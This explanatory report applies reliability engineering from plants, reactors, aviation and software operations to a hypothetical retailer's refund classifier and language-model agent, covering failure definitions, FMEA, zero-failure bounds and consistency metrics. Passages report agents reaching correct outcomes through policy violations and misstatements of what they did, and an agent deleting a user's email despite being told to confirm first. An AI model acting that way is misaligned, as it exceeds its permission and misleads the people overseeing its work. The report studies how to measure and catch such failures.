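# Automation reliability principles and how far they apply to machine-learning decision systems in business

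## What automation reliability guidance says and what it assumes

Automation reliability guidance consists of the standards, regulations and working practices that engineers use to make automatic systems dependable. Most of it was developed for chemical plants, reactors and aircraft, and software companies later wrote their own version for services that must run day and night. Firms now use machine-learning systems to make decisions about refunds, credit, hiring and daily operations, and the older guidance is the obvious place to look for advice on how far to trust them. How well each rule applies to these systems depends on what it assumes about the machine, its surroundings and the people nearby.

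### Where the rules came from

In a chemical plant, some instruments keep the process within its normal limits, while protective equipment takes the plant to a safe state if a reading passes a set limit. A safe state is one in which stopping causes only acceptable harm. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major accident hazards, tells operators to keep the protective equipment sufficiently independent of the ordinary controls. This guards against common-cause failure, in which several components fail together for a shared reason.

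Nuclear regulation put similar ideas into law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's General Design Criteria, which date from 1971, require that no single failure can disable the system that protects the reactor. Staff must be able to test that system while the reactor runs. If it loses electric power or instrument air, it must fail into a safe state or another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable. Designers should also build its duplicate channels on different principles, as far as practical.

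*System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out a fail-safe concept for aircraft design. Designers must assume that any single part will fail on any one flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result is not catastrophic. The circular lists eleven techniques for keeping failures from becoming catastrophic, including backup systems, separation, failure warnings, crew procedures and parts whose condition staff can check, and it adds that one technique alone is seldom enough. The FAA did not begin attaching probabilities to system failures until 1982, as aircraft took on more safety-critical functions, and it still treats the calculations as a supplement to engineering judgement.

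Google's *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering, the company's name for having software engineers run its services, calls 100% the wrong reliability target for nearly everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. The business picks a target, say 99.99%, and the remaining 0.01% becomes an "error budget" that developers may use up by launching new features. Reactor engineers would not describe failure this way, but HSE also aims for a tolerable level of risk rather than zero, so software operations and nuclear safety differ less than their language suggests.

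Across the four fields the same rules keep coming back:

- Define failure before making any claim about how often it happens.
- Test the system before use, and go on testing it in service.
- Add redundancy, which the FAA defines as "more than one independent means" of doing a given job.
- Provide a fallback, so that something acceptable happens when the main system fails or someone switches it off.
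- Monitor, and call a person only when there is something for that person to do.
- Keep people able to intervene, with controls within reach and procedures written in advance. Google found that on-call engineers with a written playbook restored service about three times as fast as engineers who improvised.
- Control changes. By Google's rough count, 70% of outages follow a change to a live system, so its engineers release changes gradually and keep a way to undo them.

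### What reliability means

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines reliability as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". A companion entry expresses this ability as a probability, written R(t1, t2) for the interval between two times. The interval can be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance, as long as the engineer states the unit. For decision software, the natural unit is often the decision.

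Anyone applying that definition has to specify several things. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list three: what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will meet, and under what conditions the guarantee holds. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask for a failure definition, a description of the conditions and documented evidence. Two terms follow from these requirements. The operating envelope is the range of inputs, users, tools and circumstances that a reliability claim covers. Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, measured for example in decisions, hours or tool calls.

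Accuracy is a narrower measure than reliability: the share of cases in a particular test that a system gets right. It doesn't specify a period of use or any conditions beyond those of the test, and it doesn't distinguish the mistakes that matter from those that don't. A refund model that scored 98% on last spring's requests may score 98% next spring, but the score gives no reason to expect it. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy across recent models.

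Availability is readiness to work when called on. The term "reliability" is sometimes used for availability, which can mislead a business. Google describes reliability as a function of how long a service runs before it fails and how long engineers take to repair it. That is closer to availability, because repair time is not part of reliability when it is defined as operation "without failure". A refund service that is available 99.99% of the time leaves about one request in 10,000 unanswered. If 2% of its answers are wrong, it also makes about 200 bad decisions over the same 10,000 requests, and a dashboard that tracks only availability will show none of them.

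Safety concerns harm, and a system can be reliable without being safe. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a low-pressure alarm on a water supply that a site relied on for firefighting. A fall in pressure was the signal to bring in another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but the pressure trapped in the line stayed high and the alarm never sounded. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but its designers wanted to know whether there was any water.

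### One retailer, three systems

If a hypothetical retailer decides 10,000 refund requests a day and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 200 wrong decisions a day, or about one every seven minutes. These include both wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. If the errors were independent, the chance of having made none would drop below one half after 35 decisions, which take about five minutes. The retailer therefore cannot sensibly require a day "without failure" if every wrong decision counts as a failure. It has to define failure differently, perhaps as a day with more than a set number of errors, or as any single wrongful payment above a set amount.

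Suppose first that the retailer uses a rule-based program. A developer has programmed it to pay a refund when the customer returns the item unopened within 30 days and has had fewer than three refunds that year. The 200 daily errors come from situations that the policy's writers did not foresee, or from bad data, such as a delivery date that the courier never recorded. An analyst who sees a bad decision can find and change the line of code that produced it.

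If the retailer replaces the program with a trained classifier, developers gather several hundred thousand past requests, each with the staff's decision, and fit a model that scores new requests. The retailer pays when the score is above a threshold. Nobody has written down what a valid claim is, so the past decisions serve as the definition, including any mistakes and habits the staff had.

The last version is an agent, a language-model system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as databases and payment systems. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, consults the refund policy, decides, and issues the payment itself. This means it can fail in new ways, such as making the right decision but paying twice, or paying the right sum after opening customer records without authorization. It can also write out its reasons, but these are a less reliable guide than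 a line of code because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

The classifier and the agent are both learned decision systems, meaning software whose decisions come from a model fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. The error rate is 2% in all three versions, so that comparisons between them focus on how mistakes arise and who could find them.

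The FAA's distinction between failures and errors is hard to apply to learned systems. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. When the classifier refuses a valid claim, nothing has stopped working, and the same model would have given the same request the same score a day earlier. The refusal looks more like a design error that shows up only on some inputs. Rule programs contain design errors too, but an engineer can read a rule, compare it with the policy and remove the error.

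Aviation faced a milder form of this problem well before machine learning. In 1998 an advisory group told the FAA that techniques for conventional, non-complex systems might not adequately cover highly integrated ones that relied on software. The regulator and manufacturers turned to development assurance, a planned set of checks on how people write requirements and build and verify the system. Carmakers have a comparable standard, ISO/PAS 21448. Rabanser and colleagues note that it deals with failures caused by sensor limits even when every component works as designed. Pan and colleagues describe a smaller, workplace example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced and a language model presents it as current. A technician follows it and takes the wrong action, though no single component appears to have failed.

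### Five assumptions

The rules rest on five assumptions: that someone can specify correct behaviour, that the system and its conditions stay stable, that people can notice failures, that backups fail independently, and that a person can judge the output and act in time. Researchers disagree about how far the established methods apply when these assumptions weaken. Pan and colleagues think they still apply if engineers reinterpret the terms, so that retraining a model counts as a repair and exposure can be measured in tool calls. Rabanser and colleagues are more doubtful about agents, arguing that the classical probability formula needs a fixed mix of tasks, a fixed environment and a single definition of failure, and that agents currently have none of these. Much of their argument concerns agents that may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. The retailer's agent has only a few tools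 and handles one kind of request, so its owner can describe its operating conditions far more fully, although customers can still write anything in the message box.

Specification was already a weak point in conventional control systems. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) draws on an analysis of 34 incidents that goes back to 1995. According to a trade summary, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the main cause of 44% of the incidents, more than twice the share of any other cause. Changes after commissioning came next at 20%. The sample is small, and a set of incidents cannot show how often well-specified systems fail. These were also industrial control systems, whose required behaviour is a matter of pressures and valves, whereas the retailer has to specify when a customer's account of a damaged parcel is believable.

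Engineers of physical plant have partly been able to deal with unstable conditions by designing with a margin. The NRC criteria tell designers to allow for natural hazards using the site's historical record, plus a margin because that record is short and imprecise. This is sensible for floods, which don't adapt to defences, but people who make false refund claims study the refund system and change their stories when one stops working. The system may also change whenever the retailer retrains the classifier, edits the policy document or moves the agent to a newer language model. Pan and colleagues treat reliability evidence as expired once the model, the documents it draws on or its tools have changed.

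The FAA calls a failure latent if nobody detects it when it happens. Engineers work hard to keep such failures few and short-lived. HSE warns that where automatic diagnosis is poor, the integrity of a protective system depends critically on how often staff test it. Most wrong refunds are latent because a customer who received a refund they weren't owed has no reason to complain, while a customer whose valid claim was refused may do so. The retailer would not know its 2% figure unless someone judged a sample of finished decisions again.

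In aviation, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent of each other. If the retailer has a second model check the first, and developers fitted both to the same past decisions, then by that standard the second model does not count as a backup until the retailer shows that the two fail independently.

Plant engineers have never assumed that operators are very reliable. HSE typically puts the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action on demand at one in ten. The lowest figure it allows is one in a hundred, for sites that have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Both figures assume a well-designed control room, where HSE recommends a written response to each safety alarm that is simple, obvious and always the same. No such written response exists for a disputed parcel. Bainbridge (1983)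 also observed in *Ironies of Automation* that a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer is used because it decides better than the person. The agent also leaves less time for checking, since its payment can leave the account seconds after the decision unless the retailer builds in a delay.

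## Defining failure and showing how rare it is

### Failure, envelope and evidence

If a manager at the retailer reports that the refund agent is "99.9% reliable", others can check the figure only if they know what counted as a failure, which requests the agent was handling, and who looked at the results. Pan and colleagues call these the failure definition, the operating envelope and the evidence, and draw them as the corners of a "reliability triangle". They treat a claim that lacks any one of them as invalid. Changing the failure definition alone can change the score. The agent scores 98% on the day's 10,000 decisions if every wrong decision counts, but 99.95% if only wrongful payments above $1,000 count, because there were five of those.

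In this scheme, the definition of failure has to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes, so it includes policy violations, unauthorized actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. The operating envelope covers expected changes and attacks as well as ordinary use. The evidence combines tests before launch with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards.

A usable claim for the refund agent could define a failure as any payment or refusal that a senior member of staff would reverse after reviewing the whole file, or any decision that the agent reached through a step the refund policy forbids. A severe failure would be a wrongful payment above $1,000 or the disclosure of another customer's details. The envelope would cover requests made in English through the website for orders under $2,000 placed in the last 90 days, including requests from customers who lie. The evidence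 would be a random sample of 3,000 decisions from October, which two people judged separately. The claim would fit on half a page, and a manager could tell from it that telephone requests and decisions made in January are not covered.

Pan and colleagues count it as a success when the agent detects that it cannot settle a case and refers it to a person. The claim therefore also needs to include the share of requests that the agent decides itself, because otherwise an agent that referred every request would have a perfect record.

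### Right result, forbidden route

Suppose the agent pays a refund that the customer is owed but skips the identity check. A test that compares the final state of the database with the expected one will count this as a success, but an agent that skips the check may later pay a refund to someone other than the customer.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success" and measured how common it is. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent is given a written policy and a set of tools and handles requests, such as refunds, from simulated airline or shop customers. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task, then applied six further checks to the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. They checked whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed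 to have done, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. Depending on the model and the setting, between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check. With these checks applied, GPT-5's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral had originally scored higher than Kimi on these tasks, but its rate fell from 68% to 16%, below Kimi's 27%.

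Those percentages probably overstate the share a retailer would call forbidden. The scoring is all or nothing, so misstating the returns policy to a customer who got the right refund counts as much as making an unauthorized payment. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own, though people who checked 150 of its judgements agreed with 89% of them. Newer models have since replaced all three. But even if the agent reached only 1% of its 9,800 correct outcomes by a forbidden route, that would add 98 failures a day to the retailer's existing 200.

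### Listing failures in advance

Engineers usually start looking for failures before they have any data, using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes FMEA as a bottom-up method in which the analyst starts from component failures and predicts their effects.

1. Divide the system into parts or steps.
2. For each one, write down the ways it could fail. These are the failure modes.
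3. Write down the likely cause and the effect of each.
4. Score each mode, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, for occurrence (how often it will happen) and for detection, where a high score means that the fault is hard to notice.
5. Multiply the scores. The product is the risk priority number, which *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes researchers trying to calculate with machine learning.
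6. Add controls to the modes with the highest numbers, and score them again.

For the refund agent, with invented scores, three lines of the analysis might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the same refund twice | Payment tool times out after paying, and the agent tries again | Retailer loses the price of the item | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
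| Refuses a valid claim | Customer describes the damage in unfamiliar words | Customer loses money and may leave | 5 | 6 | 7 | 210 |
| Quotes another customer's order | Two accounts share a name | Privacy breach | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |

A payment system that rejects a second refund for the same item would cut the occurrence score for double payments to 1 and the product to 6. Having staff judge a random sample of refusals again might cut the detection score for wrongful refusals from 7 to 4 and the product to 120.

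Multiplying the scores is crude because they are ranks, and a severity of 9 is not necessarily three times as bad as a severity of 3. The table places a privacy breach below a wrongful refusal, but the retailer's lawyers would probably reverse that order. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted FMEA to agents by replacing detection with exposure, meaning how widely a failure's effects spread and how long they last. They used four severity levels from a US military safety standard and sent every failure at the top two levels to a person. When they tried this on an agent that carries out an audit procedure, 243 findings went to people and 10,210 less severe ones went to automatic tracking.

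FMEA handles the double payment well, because a particular part fails in a known way and a few lines of code prevent it. The wrongful refusal is much harder, because the classifier has no separate part for broken crockery that an analyst could examine. The failure mode "misjudges an unusual description" covers an unlimited number of messages, which nobody can list beforehand. Ready-made lists are useful reminders. Pan and colleagues give twelve failure modes for AI systems, with typical causes, warning signs and controls, and *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) gives fifteen, including a poor fit with business rules. But an entry such as "brittleness" names a whole class of failures, and the retailer would still have to find out which wordings its own agent misjudges.

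Occurrence scores are a further weakness. Plant engineers can take them from records of similar valves and pumps, but a new agent has no such history, and another model's history may not apply. Cao and colleagues reviewed the 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand, and the most common type of violation differed by model. For GPT-5 it was actions that broke the policy (35% of its violations), for Kimi it was false statements about the policy (48%), and for Mistral it was wrong or invented data, including arithmetic errors in refunds (28%). A retailer that switches models will have to score its list again.

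Boston and colleagues also found that a good list of errors can be of little use early in a system's development. They planted five kinds of error in sets of audit documents and ran an early version of their agent over them. The monitors could not tell the documents with planted errors from the clean ones, because faults in how the agent's stages fitted together masked everything else. This was one immature system working on synthetic documents, so the result doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. It suggests that the retailer should get the connections between its agent, order database and payment tool working before it tries to measure the agent's judgement by sampling decisions and counting errors.

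### What a clean test is worth

Suppose the retailer checks n decisions and finds no severe failure. If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

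p ≈ 3/n.

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n cases with no failures would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. They credit it to Hanley and apply it to series of more than 30 patients.

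To support a claim of fewer than 1 severe failure in 1,000 decisions, then, the retailer needs 3,000 clean decisions. For 1 in 10,000 it needs 30,000. (The exact figures are 2,995 and 29,956.) The agent makes that many decisions in a few days, and most of the cost lies in checking them:

| Claimed ceiling on failures | Clean decisions needed | Days of the retailer's traffic | Checking time at 3 minutes each |
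|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300 | 150,000 hours |

The bound is a pessimistic upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If 3,000 decisions contain no overpayment, no privacy breach and no double payment, adding the three separate bounds gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 for the rate of any of these failures. Counting all three as one kind of failure gives 1 in 1,000 from the same data.

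This test is no use for ordinary errors, because at an error rate of 2%, the chance of getting through 300 decisions without one is only about 1 in 400. The retailer should estimate the rate of ordinary errors instead. Finding 60 in a sample of 3,000 decisions would put it between roughly 1.5% and 2.5%.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses what to do when a severe failure occurs during the test. The question arose in the assessment of a software system for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The target was fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands, with 99% confidence instead of 95%, which requires 4,603 demands without a failure. One proposal was to fix any fault that appeared and restart the same test. Littlewood and Wright objected that this disregards the earlier failures, since a system of any quality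 will eventually pass if its owners keep repeating the test. Under their rule, if the system fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system must complete another 5,635 without a failure.

The retailer could easily make the same mistake. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 decisions has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 3,000 decisions without a failure. If the developers adjust its instructions and retest it after every failed test, the agent has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts, even if none of the changes reduces its failure rate.

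Littlewood and Wright also objected that a bound on the failure rate does not directly answer the practical question of whether the system will get through the next month or year. They prefer to calculate the probability that it will. If the tester begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean decisions (those without a severe failure), the chance that the next m will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean decisions, the retailer has only a 23% chance of getting through its next day of 10,000 without a severe failure. After 30,000, the chance is 75%. The starting assumption is harsh, since few people would think a failure rate of 90% as likely as one of 0.1%, but the calculation is a useful check on how reassuring a clean test should be.

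### Rates too small to test

Aircraft control software faces far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. If the failure rate is constant, such a system runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but even with 10,000 copies the first failure would take 114 years on average, and they add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. A single failure is also very weak evidence. A test with tolerable error rates waits for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

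One way around this is to fix bugs as they are found and extrapolate from the improvement, but for one experimental program, finding the last necessary bug would take 42 years even with tests running at 1,000 times normal speed. Having several separately written programs vote does not escape the problem either, because the favourable calculation assumes that they fail independently. Testing therefore cannot establish that software is this reliable, although it may be.

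Most business decisions fall far outside the range Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability", which means failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour. They use "moderate reliability" for rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million per hour. The retailer's agent makes about 417 decisions an hour, so one severe failure in a million decisions would mean one about every 2,400 hours, or 100 days, which is within the moderate range. An ordinary wrong refund costs the price of a kettle, and staff can usually correct it.

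The limit does apply to rare disasters. If the retailer wants to be sure that its agent will leak the whole customer database no more than once in 50 years, by the rule of three it needs 150 years of operation without such a leak. Simulated traffic could shorten the time, but only if the simulation included whatever would cause the leak, and nobody knows what that is. It makes more sense to prevent the agent from accessing the database in bulk, a restriction an engineer can check directly.

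### The premises in a refund department

The 3/n rule is easy to derive because it assumes a constant failure rate, independent trials, test cases like those in real use, and a tester who can recognise a failure. All of these assumptions are less likely to hold for refunds than for reactors.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing is even harder when the failure rate isn't constant, because testers would have to estimate it at each point in the mission. The classifier's overall failure rate can change even if nobody retrains it, because it depends on what customers send. Suppose it fails severely on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests and on 1 in 100 claims for damaged electronics, and these claims make up 1% of requests. Its overall rate is then about 2 in 10,000. If a television sale raises the share of these claims to 10%, the rate rises to about 11 in 10,000 without any change to the model,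 which is a simple case of drift.

Littlewood and Wright explain that independence was a fair assumption for the reactor because demands to shut down come far apart and the system keeps no memory of the previous one. Refund requests, however, tend to come in batches. One courier's faulty scanner can produce dozens of similar claims, and a false story that works will spread. If 3,000 test decisions really consist of 300 groups of ten that pass or fail together, the bound is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000.

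*Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US nuclear regulator, explains that ordinary software fails in the same way whenever the same conditions recur, so the randomness in its failures comes entirely from its surroundings. A language-model agent can handle a request correctly in the morning and get the identical request wrong in the afternoon, so one pass on a test case is weaker evidence than it would be for a conventional program.

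To test a digital control system at a research reactor under realistic conditions, Chu and colleagues took accident sequences from the site's own risk assessment, simulated the temperatures, pressures and flows in each, and fed the system 10,000 cases. The retailer can test its classifier more easily, by replaying last month's requests. It cannot test the agent this way, because what a customer writes next depends on what the agent has just asked. Testers use simulated customers instead, which introduces new faults. In τ-bench, Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry the action out, and the benchmark recorded some accidental successes.

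A test can also be unrealistic because it is too small. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried out an agent on a dummy inbox before connecting it to her real one. She had told it to confirm before acting, but the real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and started deleting her email. She stopped it by shutting down the computer. This is only an anecdote, but the dummy inbox was a sensible precaution, and few people would have thought to include inbox size in an operating envelope.

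Pan and colleagues suggest deliberately testing under difficult conditions, with reworded queries, failing tools and planted traps, because random sampling will seldom include the worst conditions. Such tests are good for finding faults, but their failure rate is not the rate in normal use, so the retailer should keep the two kinds of result separate.

The last premise is that someone knows the right answer. Even for a reactor, establishing it took some work. Chu and colleagues saw a few shutdown signals come early or late, and concluded after analysis that the likely cause was inaccurate input and output hardware. They attributed one apparent failure that they could not reproduce to the test equipment. Boston and colleagues point out that the correctness of many agent outputs is a matter of professional judgement, and that human reviewers disagree on borderline cases.

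Reviewers' mistakes can make a test too lenient or too strict. If they spot only half of the severe failures, a clean run of n decisions supports a bound of 6/n, so the retailer needs 6,000 clean decisions rather than 3,000. If they wrongly flag 1 good decision in 200, a perfect agent will show about 15 apparent failures in a test of 3,000 and will almost never pass. The AI judge in Cao and colleagues' study was wrong in roughly a tenth of the cases that people checked. A judge with that error rate can help sort decisions, but it cannot certify a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 unless people re-examine the decisions it flags and a sizeable sample of those it passes.

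### Counting failures in service

After launch, failures will occur and the retailer can count them, so it no longer has to rely on a run without failures. The table below lists the changes that Pan and colleagues say each established method needs when it is applied to an AI system. The last column applies their list to refunds.

| Established method | What changes for AI | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
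| Reliability over a stated period | The required function includes reasoning, retrieval and tool calls | A correct payment without the identity check is a failure |
| Failure mode analysis and failure reporting | Failures also arise in memory, in conduct and between components, and incident reports need denominators | Complaints per 10,000 decisions |
| Accelerated testing | Stress comes from rewording, unbalanced training data and traps | A test set full of false claims |
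| Change detection | Successive cases depend on each other, which upsets standard tests | Fifty claims from one late delivery van |
| Models of repeated events | Exposure may be miles, task-hours or tool calls | Double payments per 10,000 payment calls |
| Reliability growth | Retraining or a policy change counts as a repair | Error rate before and after a change to the agent's instructions |
| Written reliability case | Evidence expires when the model, documents or tools change | A version number on every claim |

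They illustrate the counting with self-driving cars because they know of no public record of failures by language-model agents that also shows how much the agents were used. California requires companies that test such cars to report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode and are not the same as crashes. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019, together with the miles driven each month.

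| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Distinguishable from no change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

Waymo had the lowest rate per mile of the four companies, and Zoox's was seven times higher. Waymo also had the highest raw count, and Pony AI the lowest, but Waymo's cars had driven about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's fewer than 100,000. Raw counts can mislead the retailer in December too. If requests rise from 10,000 a day to 25,000 and errors from 200 to 400, the error count doubles while the error rate falls from 2% to 1.6%.

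The table's last column depends on how much the monthly figures vary. The usual model for counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that their variance equals their mean. Real counts often vary more than that, which statisticians call overdispersion, and an apparent trend may then reflect only a few unusual months. Waymo's counts had about twice the variance that the model expects. Under the Poisson assumption, its 2.1% monthly improvement had a standard error of 1.1 points and looked like weak evidence of progress. Correcting for the extra variance multiplies the standard error by roughly the square root of two, to 1.6 points, and the improvement is no longer distinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course for Waymo was to keep monitoring and not report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain distinguishable from zero after the same correction.

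If the retailer averages 200 errors a day and the errors are independent, the daily count should normally vary by about 14 either way. A day with 170 errors would then look like a real improvement. If errors come in batches and the variance is four times larger, the normal variation is about 28, and a day with 170 errors is unremarkable.

The correction widens the margin of error but does not explain why some months were worse. Pan and colleagues mention changes in the fleet and routes as possible reasons. They also caution that a disengagement depends partly on a human decision, so the count misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over. A refund department that counts the decisions its staff overturn has the same problem, because the count will fall if the agent improves or if staff get busy and stop checking decisions.

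## Consistent and predictable behaviour compared with average accuracy

### Two agents with the same average

An error rate is an average, and two agents with the same average can be very different to manage. Suppose the retailer is considering two cheaper refund agents, each of which gets 90% of requests right. The steady agent always gets the same 90% right and the same 10% wrong, while the erratic agent has a 90% chance of getting any given request right. Either would make about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 decisions a day.

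The steady agent's mistakes probably have something in common. If it always mishandles orders that arrive in several parcels, a few tests will show this, and the retailer can send those orders to staff and leave the rest to the agent. The erratic agent's mistakes have no pattern. Two customers with identical claims can get different answers. Anyone making a false claim can keep resubmitting it, and the chance of at least one wrongful payment passes one half at the seventh attempt. If runs were independent, the retailer could raise the erratic agent's success rate to 97.2% by taking the majority answer of three runs, but this would not improve the steady agent's rate.

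Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as outcome consistency. They run each task several times, work out the share of runs that succeed, p, and average the following over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if the runs split evenly. For the steady agent, p is always 1 or 0, so its outcome consistency is 1.0. The erratic agent's is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that grants the same refund request in three of five runs would score 0.04 on that request. Because p and 1 − p give the same score, the retailer can measure the consistency of pay-or-refuse decisions without knowing which answer is right.

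Another measure, written pass^k, is the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If the runs are independent, it is p^k averaged over tasks, where p is the chance of success on a single run of a task. For eight runs, such as eight customers making the same claim, the steady agent scores 90% and the erratic one scores 0.9⁸, or 43%. A different measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of the k runs succeeds, which gives the erratic agent almost 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try eight drafts and keep the one that works, but a refund agent has usually paid or refused the claim after one run. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting the all-runs measure because an average shows only capability.

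An agent that fails every time scores 1.0 for outcome consistency, the same as one that always succeeds. The score still depends partly on accuracy, since an agent that is right 90% of the time cannot score below 0.64, while one that is right half the time can score anything from 0 to 1. The score is also too high when there are few runs. Over five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.71, because it would succeed all five times on 59% of tasks by luck.

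### Four properties and their formulas

Rabanser and colleagues looked for properties that engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control all ask for. They chose consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and divided these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

Consistency covers the agent's actions and costs as well as its results. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy and pays the refund, but on the next run reads the policy first. It scores 1 for its mix of actions, which is identical in both runs, but only one third for their sequence, because two of the three positions have changed. Cost consistency depends on how widely costs vary relative to their average. If runs cost 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

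Robustness is accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent gets 90% of requests right, but only 81% when customers word them differently, it scores 0.9. The other disturbances in the study are failing tools and harmless format changes, such as a database that switches from returning "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

Predictability concerns whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Three formulas measure this, and four invented refund decisions are enough to work through them:

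| Refund | Confidence | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.9 | Right (1) | 0.01 |
| Lamp | 0.8 | Right (1) | 0.04 |
| Toaster | 0.7 | Wrong (0) | 0.49 |
| Rug | 0.6 | Right (1) | 0.16 |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. To measure the error, an analyst groups decisions into bands of similar confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and weights each gap by the band's share of all decisions:

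calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in band b and N is the total. The kettle and lamp have an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.15. The toaster and rug have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.5, also a gap of 0.15, so the calibration error is 0.15. Putting all four in one band would give an error of zero, because average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. The result therefore depends partly on the choice of bands.

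Discrimination, which here has nothing to do with unfair treatment, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

discrimination = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence) / (all right–wrong pairs)

The toaster is the only wrong answer, so pairing it with each right answer gives three pairs. The kettle and lamp rank above it but the rug ranks below, so two thirds of the pairs are in the right order. Random confidence scores would give about one half.

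The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence c and the result y:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

The four squared gaps add up to 0.70, so the Brier score is 0.175. A lower score is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the calibration error and the Brier score from 1 so that a higher number is always better.

These measures can give very different results when errors are rare. If the retailer's present agent states 98% confidence in every decision and is right 98% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.0196 looks excellent. But because its confidence is always the same, it doesn't help to find the day's 200 wrong decisions. A retailer that hopes to pass doubtful cases to staff needs confidence scores that discriminate well between right and wrong decisions.

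Safety has a narrow meaning in the study: how often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do. Each run that breaks a rule gets a weight for its worst violation, 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Then

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average weight of those runs).

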